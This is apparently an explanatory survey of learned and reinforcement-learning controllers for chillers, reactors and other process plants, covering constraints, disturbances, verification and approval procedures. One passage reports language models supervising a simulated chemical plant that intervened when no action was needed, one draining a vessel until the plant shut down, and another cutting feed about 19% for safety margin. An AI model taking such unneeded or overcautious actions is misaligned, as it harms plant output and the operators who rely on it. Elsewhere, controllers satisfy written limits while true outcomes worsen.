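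Suppose the limit is 45 °F (about 7 °C). If the networks predict 44.2 ± 0.5 for one action, the total is 44.7 and the action passes. If they predict 44.6 ± 0.6 for another, the total is 45.2 and the controller discards it, even though the average prediction is below the limit.

With a margin of one standard deviation, an action that only just passed would still have a 16% chance of breaking the limit, if the errors were normally distributed and σ measured them correctly. With α = 2, the first action would fail too, because 44.2 + 1.0 = 45.2, which exceeds the limit.

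However, σ measures how much the networks disagree, which may have little to do with how wrong they are. Suppose all ten predict 1 °F too low. The controller then uses 44.2 ± 0.5 for the first action and allows it, when the correct prediction would be 45.2 ± 0.5. No reasonable α solves this, because an error shared by all ten networks shifts their average without changing σ.

The trial's networks could easily share errors because they had the same architecture and training data, and differed only in their random starting weights and the order of the data. The old controller had kept many settings constant, so early versions of the model often based their predictions only on the state of the plant, not on the proposed action. Ten networks with this fault could make nearly the same prediction about an action whose effect none of them had learned. The team found the problem by comparing the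 predicted effects of actions with what engineers expected. They then restricted each network's inputs to the relevant ones, and later trained only on data generated by the learned controller, which covered a wider range of settings.

Daily retraining can correct a shared error once later readings contradict it. But if the supply-water sensor reads 2 °F too low, the networks learn to predict the faulty readings. The records then show the limit holding at 45 °F while the building receives water at 47 °F.

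### Learning the parameters of a recipe

Many chemical plants make products in batches from a recipe, such as "increase the feed at this rate until the tank contains this much, then hold this temperature". In *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control*, Brandner and Lucia (2025) keep the recipe's structure fixed and let a policy choose the numbers.

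They simulated a different industrial polymerisation reactor from Durkin and colleagues'. The recipe has three phases and 14 parameters, including feed rates, temperature setpoints, the conditions for ending a phase and the tuning of a PID controller. At the start of each phase, the policy reads the reactor's state and sets that phase's parameters one at a time. PID loops then run the phase to its end, and the policy receives the total reward for it.

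The policy therefore makes 14 decisions per batch instead of choosing every valve movement. Even an untrained policy follows a workable recipe, and an operator can read the plan for a phase before it begins. This makes the controller less flexible, because within a phase only the PID loops respond to events.

Brandner and Lucia tested their policies on 50 simulated batches with different starting conditions. The recipe policies broke no limits and on average finished more than an hour faster than a fixed recipe with reasonable parameters. The researchers also trained 288 policies that controlled the reactor directly. Only 58 of these completed all 50 batches within the five hours allowed, and the safest broke limits in 1.54% of recorded states.

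That percentage amounts to about six breaches per batch, whereas 1% in the phycocyanin study meant one batch in a hundred. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* recommends reporting violations in the same terms as the guarantee a controller is supposed to meet, which would prevent this confusion.

The recipe results do not guarantee safety, because fifty batches without a breach are still compatible with a true breach rate of up to about 6% per batch, at 95% confidence. During training, only a high penalty in the reward discouraged breaches. Brandner and Lucia argue that recipes and PID controllers should be safe within a range of parameters that experts have certified, so safety depends heavily on how well the experts chose that range. Brandner and Lucia also based their recipe on the behaviour of a model predictive controller, and a plant with a poorer recipe might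 benefit less.

### When a limit becomes normal operation

Constraints can make up for an incomplete reward if someone has listed the missing outcome and it can be measured or predicted at the plant. They do not help with outcomes nobody listed, and adding a constraint can even change those outcomes, because an optimiser often runs the plant right at a limit.

This happened in the chiller trial, where the supply water had to stay at or below 45 °F. The sensors inside the chillers read 2 °F higher than the supply sensor, so at times the learned controller set the chillers to 47 °F to bring the supply water to exactly 45 °F. Luo and colleagues present this as a success, and under the written rules it was one. But a manager may have chosen 45 °F as a ceiling that the plant would rarely reach. If the water used to run at 43 °F on most days, the extra two degrees of cooling may have kept the building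 dry, and a controller that holds the water at 45 °F for weeks would remove that protection without breaking a rule.

Operating at a limit also makes breaches likely, since random variation will push the plant over it. In the phycocyanin study, a model predictive controller that used average parameter values and no margin broke a limit in 53% of batches. Pan, Petsagkourakis and colleagues explain that such a controller stays within limits only on average, so, loosely speaking, it breaks them half the time.

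Engineers can separate the two purposes by writing two limits. They might require that the water never exceeds 45 °F and that its average over a day stays at or below 43 °F. The first limit caps brief rises in temperature, and the second keeps normal operation where people expect it.

More limits also make conflicts more likely, and safety margins can create conflicts between limits that are compatible as written. Suppose the water must stay between 44 and 45 °F and the ten networks' predictions have a standard deviation of 0.6 °F. With α = 1, the average prediction must be at most 44.4 to respect the upper limit and at least 44.6 to respect the lower one, so no action satisfies both. In general, a permitted band must be at least 2ασ wide. The networks are likely to disagree more when the plant is in an unfamiliar state, so the controller may have no permitted action then.

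Somebody has to decide in advance what happens when every action seems to break a limit. In the chiller trial, the rule-based controller took over. The 2020 method instead subtracts a large penalty for each predicted breach, so it chooses roughly the action that breaks the limits least. Handing over to the baseline controller is better if that controller can cope with the situation, but it may have no better option either.

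Tighter limits can reduce output by very little or by a lot. In the phycocyanin study, the margins reduced it by about 2%. Pan, Petsagkourakis and colleagues also simulated a reactor that had to stay below 420 K for safety and hold no more than 800 litres, this time accepting a breach in 10% of batches instead of 1%. The margins reduced the share of batches in breach from 44% to 9%, but they also reduced the amount of product by 22%, from 680 to 532 units. The 22% overstates the loss, because some of the 680 units came from batches that the plant should never have run. Even so, a 9% breach rate is far too high for a temperature limit that protects people, which is one reason plants have separate safety instrumented systems.

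### The case for broad limits

A constraint can protect outcomes that nobody listed, because a limit on a setpoint restricts everything that depends on that setpoint. If a plant has run for years with chilled water between 6 and 9 °C without complaints, then damp, noise and many other things were probably tolerable in that range. In the invented chilled-water example, a cap at 9 °C achieved 96% of the possible improvement even though the objective omitted humidity.

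Limits on the rate of change work similarly. They protect pumps, valves and bacteria from sudden changes and give people time to notice that something is wrong. Both kinds of limit are action constraints, so they need no model of the plant.

Constraints protect more when they stay close to familiar operation. At one of the chiller sites, the controller could set the chillers anywhere from 40 to 52 °F (about 4 to 11 °C) and the cooling-tower water from 40 to 100 °F. The cooling-tower range is so wide that it rules out very little. The chiller range allowed settings well above the 45 °F limit on the supply water, so on its own it might not have kept the building dry.

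Limiting a setpoint to the range operators have used can also allow combinations of setpoint and conditions that they never used. Suppose operators use water at 11 °C in dry winters and never go above 8 °C in humid summers. A range taken from their records runs up to 11 °C all year, and an energy-saving controller will use 11 °C in July. An engineer could make the range depend on outdoor humidity, but only if they recognized that humidity matters. Comparing the whole combination of state and action with past records is safer. The later controller for Durkin and colleagues' reactor does this by penalizing unfamiliar combinations.

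A rate limit does little to prevent harm that builds up slowly. If the setpoint may change by 0.5 °F every five minutes, the controller can raise it from 42 to 52 °F in 100 minutes and keep it there for months. It also does not stop a controller from moving a setpoint up and down all day in small steps. Preventing that requires a limit on the number of reversals.

Staying close to familiar operation also gives up some of the benefit of learning. The old chiller controller kept the cooling-tower water setpoint constant, and a tight limit around that value would have ruled out the savings that the learned controller made by running the towers harder. It would also have left too little variation in the data for the networks to learn what the setpoint does.

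Engineers can start with a narrow range and widen it in stages. Each stage has to last long enough for slow problems such as damp or fouling to appear, and someone has to look for problems that the plant's sensors do not measure.

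## What happens when the plant is disturbed?

An omitted outcome can stay acceptable for months because the weather, feed or demand stays within a familiar range, and the specification gap may do no harm until conditions change. Suppose the building in the invented chilled-water example becomes damp above 8 °C only in humid weather, and tolerates water at 10 °C in a dry spring. Engineers test the controller in spring with a cap of 10 °C, and it chooses 10 °C. The energy cost is 84 and the humidity cost is zero, so the true cost is 84. In a humid July the controller still chooses 10 °C at the same energy cost, but the humidity cost is now 12, which raises the true cost to 96. Water at 8 °C would have had a true cost of 92.

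### Measured changes

A PID loop responds to the error, so it starts correcting only after a disturbance has moved the measurement. If a sensor measures the disturbance, such as a change in the temperature of the incoming feed, engineers can add feedforward, a correction calculated from that reading. A model predictive controller can include the reading in its predictions and check the plant's limits over its prediction horizon. Brandner and Lucia point out that PID control can respect a limit, such as a maximum reactor temperature, only indirectly through tuning.

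A learned policy can take a reading of the disturbance as an input and respond in the same step, if its training covered similar conditions. But it will use the reading only to serve its objective. A controller rewarded for saving energy might use outdoor humidity to predict the demand for cooling, and still let the building become damp.

### Unmeasured changes and integral action

Often no sensor measures the disturbance, and the controller has to respond to its effects. Take a hypothetical tank whose temperature settles at

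T = 20 + 0.5u − d

where u is the heating power in per cent and d is the effect of colder feed, which nobody measures. The setpoint is 60 °C. Normally d is zero and the tank needs 80% power. When colder feed raises d to 5, it needs 90%.

A proportional controller that adds 8 percentage points of power for each degree of error settles at 59 °C. The one-degree error raises the power to 88%, which keeps the tank at that temperature. The extra heating would stop if the error disappeared.

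Integral action removes this offset because the integral term keeps rising while the tank is too cold. The temperature can settle only when the integral term stops changing, which requires zero error. By then, the integral term supplies the extra 10 points of power. This works for a lasting step change in a stable loop if the heater has enough spare capacity.

A model predictive controller can also settle off target if its model does not account for the colder feed. Engineers usually correct this by estimating the disturbance from the difference between predicted and measured temperatures.

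Most learned policies have no such memory. Weber, Schenke and Wallscheid (2022), in *Steady-State Error Compensation in Reference Tracking and Disturbance Rejection Problems*, explain that most reinforcement learning algorithms favour networks that keep no internal state. Such a network always gives the same output for the same readings. If holding 60 °C takes an output of 80% normally and 90% when the feed is cold, the policy must settle off target in at least one of the two cases unless another reading reveals the colder feed. Imperfect training adds further errors. Durkin and colleagues found steady offsets and poorer performance near the setpoints in the policies they trained on past reactor data.

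Weber and colleagues gave their network a second output for each action. An integrator sums this output over time, and the sum becomes part of the action. In simulated tests on an electric drive and a grid-connected power converter, this reduced the steady error by up to 52% compared with a standard learned policy, but did not remove it. The integrator in a PID loop sums the error itself, so it stops moving only when the error is zero. The learned integrator stops when the network's second output is zero, and training does not guarantee that this happens exactly at the target, which probably explains the remaining error.

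Another option is to give the policy the accumulated error as an input. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Applied Control* (2025) describes a classical controller that uses this input and has no steady error after a step change in its setpoint. That guarantee depends on the controller's linear structure, so it does not automatically apply to a neural network.

The reward can also cause an offset. *Steady-State Error Compensation for Reinforcement Learning with Quadratic Rewards* (2024) cites research showing that rewards based on squared errors can leave notable steady errors, and finds that adding an integral term reduces them. In the tank example, suppose the reward is −(e² + 0.01u²), where e is the temperature error and u is the heater power in percent. Even with normal feed, the best policy uses 76.9% power and leaves the tank about 1.5 degrees too cold, because removing the remaining error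 would increase the power penalty by more than it reduced the error penalty. Better training would not correct this, because the fault is in the specification. Penalising changes in power instead of power itself would remove this reason for an offset.

Bloor, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) combined a learned policy with PID control in *Control-Informed Reinforcement Learning for Chemical Processes*. They simulated a reactor in which substance A turns into the product B, and B into a by-product. Their network sets the tuning constants of two PID loops at every step, and the loops calculate the cooling temperature and the inlet flow. The researchers trained it with three unmeasured changes in feed concentration, then tested it on a fourth that lay between them. The hybrid scored −1.38 and a policy without the PID layer scored −1.76 (higher is better). The policy without PID had settled on a compromise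 that tracked the setpoint poorly both before and after the disturbance.

The test does not show how either controller would perform after a change outside the trained range, and it includes no score for ordinary PID control. In a separate test of changing setpoints, fixed PID scored −1.77, better than the policy without PID (−2.08) but worse than the hybrid (−1.33).

Learned policies often do better in the first minutes after a disturbance than once the plant has settled. For example, *Self-Optimizing Control of Continuous Processes Based on Reinforcement Learning* reports that its learned policy had better dynamic performance under rapid disturbances than a method based on steady-state data, again on a simulated reactor.

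### Slow drift and retraining

A PID loop can hide slow drift. As a heat exchanger fouls, integral action opens the coolant valve a little further each week, so the temperature stays on target. The problem appears in the temperature record only once the valve is fully open, but an operator who watches the valve position can notice it much earlier. In a model predictive controller, the model gradually becomes wrong, and the controller's estimate of the disturbance grows until somebody updates the model.

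Engineers can retrain a learned controller on recent data. In the chiller trial, Luo and colleagues retrained the networks every day on all the data collected so far. They had to handle sudden changes as well as slow ones, because cleaning the heat exchanger makes a chiller's efficiency jump, and recalibrating a sensor makes its readings jump. The software that passed the controller's commands to the equipment also changed several times during the trial.

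New data can take a long time to outweigh old data. The trial produced about 10,000 training examples a month. If a technician recalibrates a sensor after three months, the following week supplies only about 7% of all the examples collected so far. Engineers can discard older data to speed this up, but the controller may then lose its only examples of a heatwave.

Retraining also adapts the controller to a deteriorating plant. If a chiller slowly gets dirty and becomes less efficient, the networks learn to predict its new energy use, and the controller chooses the best setpoints for the dirty machine. Unless someone compares the chiller with its earlier performance, cleaning may come later than it should. The trial provides little evidence on how well daily retraining worked, because Luo and colleagues could not test their measures separately. Each version would have had to run long enough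 to meet a variety of conditions.

### The sensor that disagreed by 2 °F

The chiller controller relied on two sensors that disagreed by 2 °F when it chose 47 °F to bring the supply reading exactly to its 45 °F limit. Luo and colleagues describe the choice as an improvement that corrected for a miscalibrated sensor.

Whether it was an improvement depends on which sensor was wrong:

| | Chiller sensor reads 2 °F too high | Supply sensor reads 2 °F too low |
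|---|---|---|
| Chiller reading | 47 °F | 47 °F |
| Supply reading | 45 °F | 45 °F |
| True water temperature | 45 °F | 47 °F |
| Limit of 45 °F | met | exceeded by 2 °F |

The two readings are the same in both cases, so the controller cannot use them to tell the cases apart. If the supply sensor is at fault, the records do not show the breach, energy use even looks better, and retraining on the same readings does not reveal the error.

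Luo and colleagues have some grounds for their interpretation. Their data include a large jump in the chiller readings after a recalibration, so chiller sensors at the site did drift. They also note that the two sensors measure the water at slightly different places, so their readings may differ even when both are accurate. However, their account of the 47 °F case mentions no independent measurement of the water.

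Engineers could easily make this measurement with a calibrated portable thermometer. They could also run the chillers one at a time. If only one chiller's sensor differs from the supply sensor, that chiller's sensor is probably wrong. If all of them differ from it by the same 2 °F, the supply sensor is most likely at fault.

A useful correction can become harmful when a technician repairs the sensor. If the chiller sensor was at fault and the technician recalibrates it, a setpoint of 47 °F starts to produce water that is actually at 47 °F. This breach is at least visible, because the supply sensor also reads 47 °F. Maintenance staff therefore need to tell whoever runs the controller before they recalibrate anything it uses.

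Conventional control has the same weakness, since a PID loop holds the sensor reading, not the true temperature, at the setpoint. If a sensor is stuck below the setpoint, the integral term keeps growing and pushes the heater or valve to its limit. A model predictive controller may treat a sensor error as a disturbance and compensate for it. An error of 2 °F may do no harm when either controller holds a setpoint well inside a limit, but a controller that saves energy by running at the limit has no margin for that error.

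Other faults are easier to detect. The chiller team found missing data, physically implausible values and sensors stuck at one reading. Automatic checks caught many of these problems during operation. When a reading was briefly missing, the software filled the gap with an earlier one. Reusing an old reading is reasonable for a slow water loop but could be dangerous in a reactor that can heat up quickly.

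### Switches of operating mode

Some chiller plants can cool water in cold weather without running their compressors, a mode called free cooling. Luo and colleagues explain that the two modes have different actions and constraints. Their controller always produced settings for both modes, and the plant used only those that applied. This kept the software simple, but a policy still needs enough data from each mode. A list of constraints written in summer may also omit ice in the cooling towers.

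A PID loop tuned for one mode may perform badly in another, so engineers often store separate tuning values for different conditions. A model predictive controller needs a model that is valid in each mode and a way to decide when to switch.

A plant can also change its behaviour without any equipment switching on or off. In the reactor that Bloor, Ahmed and colleagues simulated, raising the coolant temperature normally increases the concentration of B. Above about 390 K, the second reaction consumes so much B that further heating barely raises the concentration and eventually lowers it. A controller that keeps adding heat to correct a shortfall then makes it worse. Fixed PID and the hybrid both became unstable in this region, scoring −6.81 and −4.04 respectively. The hybrid's PID layer did not keep it stable where the plant responded differently than in training. After the researchers extended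 its training to this region, the hybrid stabilised and scored −2.07.

### The Tennessee Eastman benchmark

Researchers often test controllers on the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulation modelled on a real chemical plant. The process makes two products from four reactants. *Safety-Critical Online Control with Adversarial Disturbances* (2020) notes that the process is unstable without feedback control. The simulation has 41 measurements and 12 quantities that a controller can adjust, mostly valve positions. It shuts down if the reactor exceeds a pressure of 3,000 kPa or a temperature of 175 °C, or if the level in any of three vessels leaves its permitted range. The original version includes 20 disturbances, and the revised version has 28 disturbance channels.

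One of the hardest disturbances is a loss of the feed of reactant A. Abbas, Chasparis and Kelleher (2023), in *Specialized Deep Residual Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning-Based Controller*, trained a policy to control the valve for this feed during a 65% loss, then tested it on a 70% loss as well. The scores below are negative totals of the error in the feed flow, so values nearer zero are better:

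| Controller | 65% loss | 70% loss |
|---|---|---|
| PID | −17.71 | −23.54 |
| Learned policy | −2.58 | −12.25 |
| Learned policy plus PID | −1.85 | −6.25 |

At 70%, the learned policy alone could not restore the normal flow, yet it still scored much better than PID. Its fast response avoided more error at the start than its offset added later, at least over a five-hour run. Someone who compared only the scores could therefore miss the policy's failure to recover. Adding PID corrected much of the remaining error.

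The advantage shrank in a harder version of the task, where the policy received all 41 measurements. Plain reinforcement learning averaged −20,702, well below PID at −14,942. The best hybrid reached −14,274, with about 4% less total error than PID. Earlier attempts to control this process with reinforcement learning had also struggled to match conventional controllers.

*Large reasoning models for abnormal situation management in safety-critical industrial processes* (Alhazmi, 2026) tests a different kind of learned controller, in which general-purpose language models sit above the plant's conventional loops. The models had no training for this task. They received a summary of the plant's state and could change setpoints within limits, switch on prepared protective functions, run approved procedures, stop the plant or do nothing. The test covered 13 scenarios, each run three times for up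 to 48 simulated hours.

The plant shut down in 15 of the 39 runs with only the basic loops, and in none with the full conventional control scheme. Sonnet-5 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash also prevented every shutdown, although Sonnet-5 had one when it ran with less reasoning. GLM-5.2 had two shutdowns. The basic loops are a weak comparison because Alhazmi had disabled the protective functions that the full scheme uses and that the models could switch on. A simple table of rules, given the same information and options, prevented shutdowns as well as the best models did. Sonnet-5's clearest advantage was in diagnosis. It named the right cause at some point in all 15 runs that would otherwise have ended in a shutdown, compared with 2 of 15 for the rule table.

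In those 15 runs, Sonnet-5 fed the reactor about 19% less than the full conventional scheme did. Alhazmi attributes this to a default that puts safety margin ahead of production, so counting only shutdowns would overstate how well the plant ran. Sonnet-5's behavior also depended on the information it received. The first version of the summary gave the distance to every safety limit, but only listed product targets next to their measurements. When the task was to change the product mix, Sonnet-5 sometimes did nothing and left the mix 13.6 percentage points from its target. Once the summary stated the difference directly, the model corrected the mix in every run.

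The same loss of feed A was harmless at normal production but shut the plant down at maximum production when only the basic loops were running. An optimiser that raises production can therefore leave a plant unable to survive a disturbance, even if the optimiser breaks no limits in normal operation. Alhazmi, who works for the chemical company SABIC, tested only this simulation, with no sensor faults and no comparison to model predictive control.

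### Training on varied conditions

Engineers can prepare a policy for disturbances by varying the feed, weather and equipment in the simulator. The 2025 *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* describes an extension of this idea, in which an algorithm trains on many different simulated processes and then quickly tunes controllers for new ones. Bloor, Ahmed and colleagues point out that engineers still need to know roughly how strongly and how quickly the new process responds.

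A policy that cannot tell which condition it is in may have to compromise more as the range of conditions widens. Engineers can also simulate only the conditions they have thought of, just as they can limit only the outcomes they have thought of. If the simulator does not calculate humidity, simulating more summers will not reveal damp.

### Detecting unfamiliar states

A controller can be more cautious when the plant is in a state unlike its training data. The chiller controller was more cautious when its ten networks disagreed, but this method fails when they all make the same mistake. Abbas and colleagues used a hidden Markov model, a statistical model that sorted the plant's behaviour into four underlying states. One state matched the disturbed plant, and the learned policy acted only in that state, while PID control ran the plant the rest of the time. This worked for a disturbance like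 those in the training data. But the model always chooses the most probable of the four states, so it will assign even a completely new condition to one of them.

A second method checks whether related measurements still agree. Alhazmi's system reports an inconsistency when it exceeds two standard deviations. This threshold is useful when a model uses the report alongside other evidence, but it would be too sensitive for an alarm. If errors were normally distributed, a plant that checked 24 readings every five minutes would get about 310 false alarms a day. At four standard deviations it would get about one every two days, but it would miss smaller faults.

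Detecting a change is also easier than finding its cause. *On the Feasibility of Distinguishing Between Process Disturbances and Intrusions* (2017) compares a loss of feed A on the Tennessee Eastman process with an attack in which an intruder closes the feed valve. The flow reading falls almost identically in both cases, but an operator may need to cut production after a feed loss and reopen the valve after an attack.

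An outcome missing from the specification can also get worse while every input looks normal. The chiller controller's networks used 50 of the 176 available measurements. If a controller's inputs don't include indoor humidity, a check on those inputs may find nothing unusual even as the building becomes damp.

### What to do when the controller is unsure

Holding the last setpoint is safe only if that setpoint suits the new conditions. In the chilled-water example, a controller that holds 10 °C when humid weather arrives leaves the building damp. In an exothermic reactor, holding the feed rate while cooling weakens can let the temperature run away.

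In the Tennessee Eastman tests, both intervening and waiting led to shutdowns. The plant shut down in 15 runs when the basic loops were left to hold their setpoints. In another group of scenarios, the basic loops were sufficient on their own, but the language models still intervened in 42 of 60 runs. Forty-one of these interventions did no serious harm. In the remaining run, GLM-5.2 responded to a disturbance that would have passed by itself and drained a vessel until the plant shut down. A forward simulation had checked each action first, but it did not include the actual disturbance and examined only one action at a time. Stopping the plant is also risky because, as Alhazmi notes, process-safety incidents are concentrated in start-ups and shutdowns.

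The time left before the plant reaches a limit is a better basis for the decision. Alhazmi's system estimates it by dividing the remaining margin by the current rate of change. A reactor that is 4 K below its limit and warming by 0.5 K a minute has about eight minutes. If an operator needs ten minutes to find the cause, the controller should act before then, for example by cutting the feed to a level engineers chose in advance. If a building takes days to become damp, the controller has time to hold the setpoint and ask someone, or it can return to the customary 7 °C, which uses more energy. But this calculation works only if someone has written down the limit and a sensor can measure the quantity it applies to. For outcomes the specification omits, engineers have to choose the fallback from what they know about the plant.

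## How can a controller be checked before it is given control?

Before a learned controller sends its first setpoint to a plant, engineers can test its model on past records, run the controller in a simulator, prove some of its properties mathematically and let operators try its recommendations. Nearly all of these checks measure the controller against its written objective and limits. A controller can therefore pass them and still harm an outcome that the specification omits.

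### Tests of the prediction model

Many learned controllers choose setpoints by predicting the effect of each option. Engineers usually judge a prediction model by its error on records not used to train it. Luo and colleagues found that, in the Google and DeepMind chiller trial, this error was low even for early models whose predictions did not depend on the proposed setpoints.

For example, suppose a plant uses about 500 kW, its chilled water is at 7 °C in 98% of the records and at 8 °C in the rest, and the extra degree saves 20 kW. A model that leaves out the setpoint but is otherwise perfect will be wrong by 20 kW in 2% of the records. Its average error is 0.4 kW, or less than 0.1%. But it predicts the same energy use for 7 °C and 8 °C, so the controller can't use it to choose between them.

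The team found the fault by changing one setpoint at a time and comparing the predicted effect with what the engineers expected. In one test, they started with the chillers set to 42 °F (about 6 °C) and checked how the predicted energy use changed when the setpoint moved by 0.5 °F. In another, they changed the number of running chillers. The engineers knew that running too many at low demand wastes energy, and they used past records to find out how much. In mild weather, two chillers used more power than one when the building needed about 700 kW of cooling, but less when it needed 2,800 kW.

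The team collected a few dozen relationships of this kind and combined them into one score:

score = average over relationships r of (average over cases of |predicted change − expected change| / n_r)

The constant n_r puts the relationships on a comparable scale. This score became the main factor in deciding whether to deploy a new model. Giving the networks fewer, more relevant inputs improved the score, although the ordinary prediction error sometimes got worse.

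Even then, the model did not learn how the number of condenser-water pumps affected energy use, so the team trained only on data from the learned controller, although the old controller had produced about ten times as much. This limits what a plant can check in advance, because the data needed to pass a test may not exist until the controller has been running.

An average score can also hide a serious fault. If 29 relationships have an error of 0.1 and one has an error of 1.0, the average is only 0.13. Engineers can catch such a fault by setting a separate error limit for each important relationship. They also need to test some combinations of changes, since a model that correctly predicts the separate effects of warmer water and lower flow may still be wrong when both occur together. They can test only the quantities that the model predicts, and humidity may not be one of them.

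### Simulator tests

Engineers can run the whole controller in a simulator for weeks of simulated time and cause faults that nobody would cause on purpose in a real plant. At a Saudi gas plant, engineers used a simulator to check a learned controller's stability, its behaviour at limits and its response to a wide range of disturbances, according to Engineer Live's *Autonomous control has reached a new milestone at Aramco’s Fadhili gas plant*.

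A controller trained in a simulator will probably do well in that simulator, even where the simulator is wrong. For example, the learned controller in the Darmstadt heating network missed its target temperature by much more on the real plant than in simulation.

Engineers can reduce this problem by testing the controller on data that wasn't used to train it. The learned controller for the ENEOS Materials butadiene column was trained in a simulator, and its developers planned to test it on a year of records from the real plant. Engineers can use such records to check whether the controller would have recommended sensible moves, but not how the plant would have responded to them.

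The simulator can also be tested. *DEPLOY-RL* (Jang, Baek and colleagues, 2026) compared a papermaking simulator with held-back production records, checking the range of values, how the values varied over time, and how the process responded to a sudden change in an input. The last check matters most for control because a simulator can reproduce ordinary production well and still get the effect of a new setpoint wrong, as the chiller model did.

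Some plants have no suitable simulator. Luo and colleagues had none that accurately captured their chiller plants, and they suggest developing simulators to check changes to a model before it is used in a building.

### Formal verification

A simulator tests one case at a time, whereas formal verification tries to prove that a property holds for every case in a stated range. Consider an invented network that sets the chilled-water temperature from u, the demand for cooling as a fraction of the maximum:

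h₁ = max(0, u)

h₂ = max(0, 1 − u)

setpoint = 7 + 2h₁ + 2h₂

Engineers want to prove that the setpoint never exceeds 10 °C. The simplest method calculates the range of each quantity in turn. As u runs from 0 to 1, h₁ and h₂ can each lie anywhere between 0 and 1, so the setpoint lies between 7 and 11 °C. This range is too wide to prove the property because the calculation treats h₁ and h₂ as independent. The setpoint is actually always 9 °C, because h₂ falls whenever h₁ rises.

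Splitting the range of u in half makes the setpoint easier to bound. For u between 0 and 0.5, h₁ is at most 0.5 and h₂ is between 0.5 and 1, so the setpoint is between 8 and 10 °C. The other half of the range gives the same bounds, which completes the proof.

Splitting soon takes a lot of computation, because halving the range of every input creates 1,024 cases for ten inputs and about 10¹⁵ for the fifty plant measurements that the chiller controller used. Better methods split only where they need to and keep track of how the quantities depend on each other, but large networks remain difficult to check.

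Proving that a setpoint stays in its permitted range has little practical value, since ordinary software can enforce that range. Proving that a policy never reduces cooling when a reactor is above 360 K, for example, would be more useful. So would proving that a model predicts lower energy use for warmer water in every state, which would extend the chiller team's one-at-a-time tests from selected cases to all cases.

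A proof about the plant's temperature also needs a model of the plant and a limit on that model's error. If the model can be wrong by up to 0.5 K at each step and nothing damps the errors, the uncertainty reaches 5 K after ten steps. Engineers may then be unable to prove that a safe controller is safe. A proof about reactor temperature also does not cover noise or emissions.

### DEPLOY-RL: a rule for approving a policy

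Jang and colleagues propose DEPLOY-RL, a procedure for deciding when simulator results are good enough. It approves a trained policy, rejects it, or abstains and leaves the plant under PID control or model predictive control.

The procedure first scores the policy under particular conditions x, such as a level of sensor noise, a delay in the equipment's response and a gradual drift:

f(x) = 1 − (0.5v + 0.3·CVaR + 0.2·t/H)

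Here v is the rate at which the policy violates the plant's limits. CVaR, or conditional value at risk, measures how bad the worst 5% of outcomes are. The last term is the recovery time t as a share of the run's length H. A score below 0.8 counts as a failure. A policy counts as unsafe if it fails under more than 5% of the conditions in a "deployment contract", a list of conditions the plant may meet and how likely each one is. In the study, 70% of the contract was normal conditions and 30% was stressful ones.

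Testing every condition would take too long, so the procedure looks for the boundary where the score crosses 0.8. A statistical model called a Gaussian process estimates the score μ under untried conditions, along with its uncertainty σ. The next simulation uses the conditions with the highest value of

a(x) = −|μ(x) − 0.8| + β·σ(x) + γ·w(x)

The first term favours conditions near the boundary, the second favours uncertain ones, and w favours those common under the contract. The search took an average of 152 simulated runs. A similar method without the last term took 185, and two other methods took 280 and 320.

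A neural network then turns the search results into an estimate p̂ of the policy's risk. Because this estimate may be too low, DEPLOY-RL adds a margin using conformal prediction, a method that sets margins from errors on earlier examples. Jang and colleagues tested 500 other policies under fresh conditions from the contract and labelled each one y = 1 if it was unsafe and y = 0 if it was safe. The error for each policy is

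s = max(0, y − p̂)

which is above zero only if the policy is unsafe and the estimate was below 1. The margin q is the 451st smallest of the 500 errors. The procedure then

- approves the policy if p̂ + q ≤ 0.05
- rejects it if p̂ > 0.05
- abstains in all other cases.

For example, if q is 0.02, the procedure accepts a policy with an estimated risk of 0.01, abstains on one with 0.04, and rejects one with 0.08.

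Under this rule, a new policy from the same pool has at most a 10% chance of being both unsafe and approved. The procedure approves a policy only when p̂ and q are both at most 0.05. If an approved policy is unsafe, its error s is therefore at least 0.95, which is far above q. New policies from the same pool have errors above q at most 10% of the time.

That 10% is a share of all the candidates, not of the approved ones. If the procedure approves 50 of 100 candidates, the guarantee allows 10 of those 50, or 20%, to be unsafe.

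The measured results were better than this. In simulations of papermaking and the Tennessee Eastman process, 4.4% of the policies DEPLOY-RL approved were unsafe, compared with 8.6% for the best alternative in the main comparison. DEPLOY-RL reached a decision on 88.6% of policies, and the alternative on 79.8%. The main comparison left out the search method that took 185 runs. When Jang and colleagues included it and adjusted every method to decide on 85% of policies, its false-approval rate was 7.2%, compared with 4.8% for DEPLOY-RL.

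The guarantee requires the new policy to be like a random draw from the same pool as the 500 earlier ones. The researchers built that pool from 18 training configurations and 28 random starting points. A plant that trains a hundred policies and submits only the best one breaks this assumption. A controller that retrains daily, as the chiller controller did, becomes a new policy each day.

The contract must also describe the real conditions. When the simulated conditions differed from it by 10%, false approvals rose to 7.2%, and at 30% they reached 19.4%. Regular recalibration reduced the rate at 30% to 9.2%. The guarantee applies only to the simulator, so Jang and colleagues also recommend checking the simulator against the plant and running the policy in shadow mode, where it makes decisions that nobody carries out.

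The biggest assumption is that the score measures what matters. A policy with a violation rate of 10%, a tail risk of 0.3 and a recovery time equal to a fifth of the run scores 0.82 and passes. If the violation rate is the share of time spent outside the limits, this policy would be outside them for 48 minutes of an eight-hour papermaking run. The contract can also hide poor performance in rare conditions. A policy that never fails in normal conditions can fail in a sixth of the stressful ones and still count as safe.

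The papermaking limits cover the paper's moisture and its weight per square metre. The score has no term for steam use or machine wear, so a policy that doubled either would get the same score. The 4.4% does not include these harms because the same score determines which policies count as unsafe. More simulations would estimate the score more precisely, but it would still omit steam use and machine wear.

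### Advisory mode and the butadiene column

Advisory mode tests the controller's recommendations on the real plant, with its actual sensors and weather, while a person still decides what to do. The best-known example of a learned controller that moved from this stage to direct control is the one on the butadiene column at ENEOS Materials' plant in Yokkaichi, Japan.

Butadiene is a raw material for synthetic rubber. The column uses steam and waste heat from other processes to separate it from substances that boil at nearly the same temperature. The supply of waste heat varies, and rain or a change in air temperature can upset the column. Conventional automatic control had not worked for two of its valves, so operators adjusted them about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady and use as much waste heat as possible.

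Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* describes how the supplier approached JSR, then the plant's owner, in 2020 for a place to demonstrate reinforcement learning. JSR's rubber business became ENEOS Materials in 2022. Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS Materials, told Control Global that the team looked for a task that needed frequent operator action, had useful data, and affected stability, quality and energy use. This choice also made the controller easier to check, because operators were already making the same decision many times a day.

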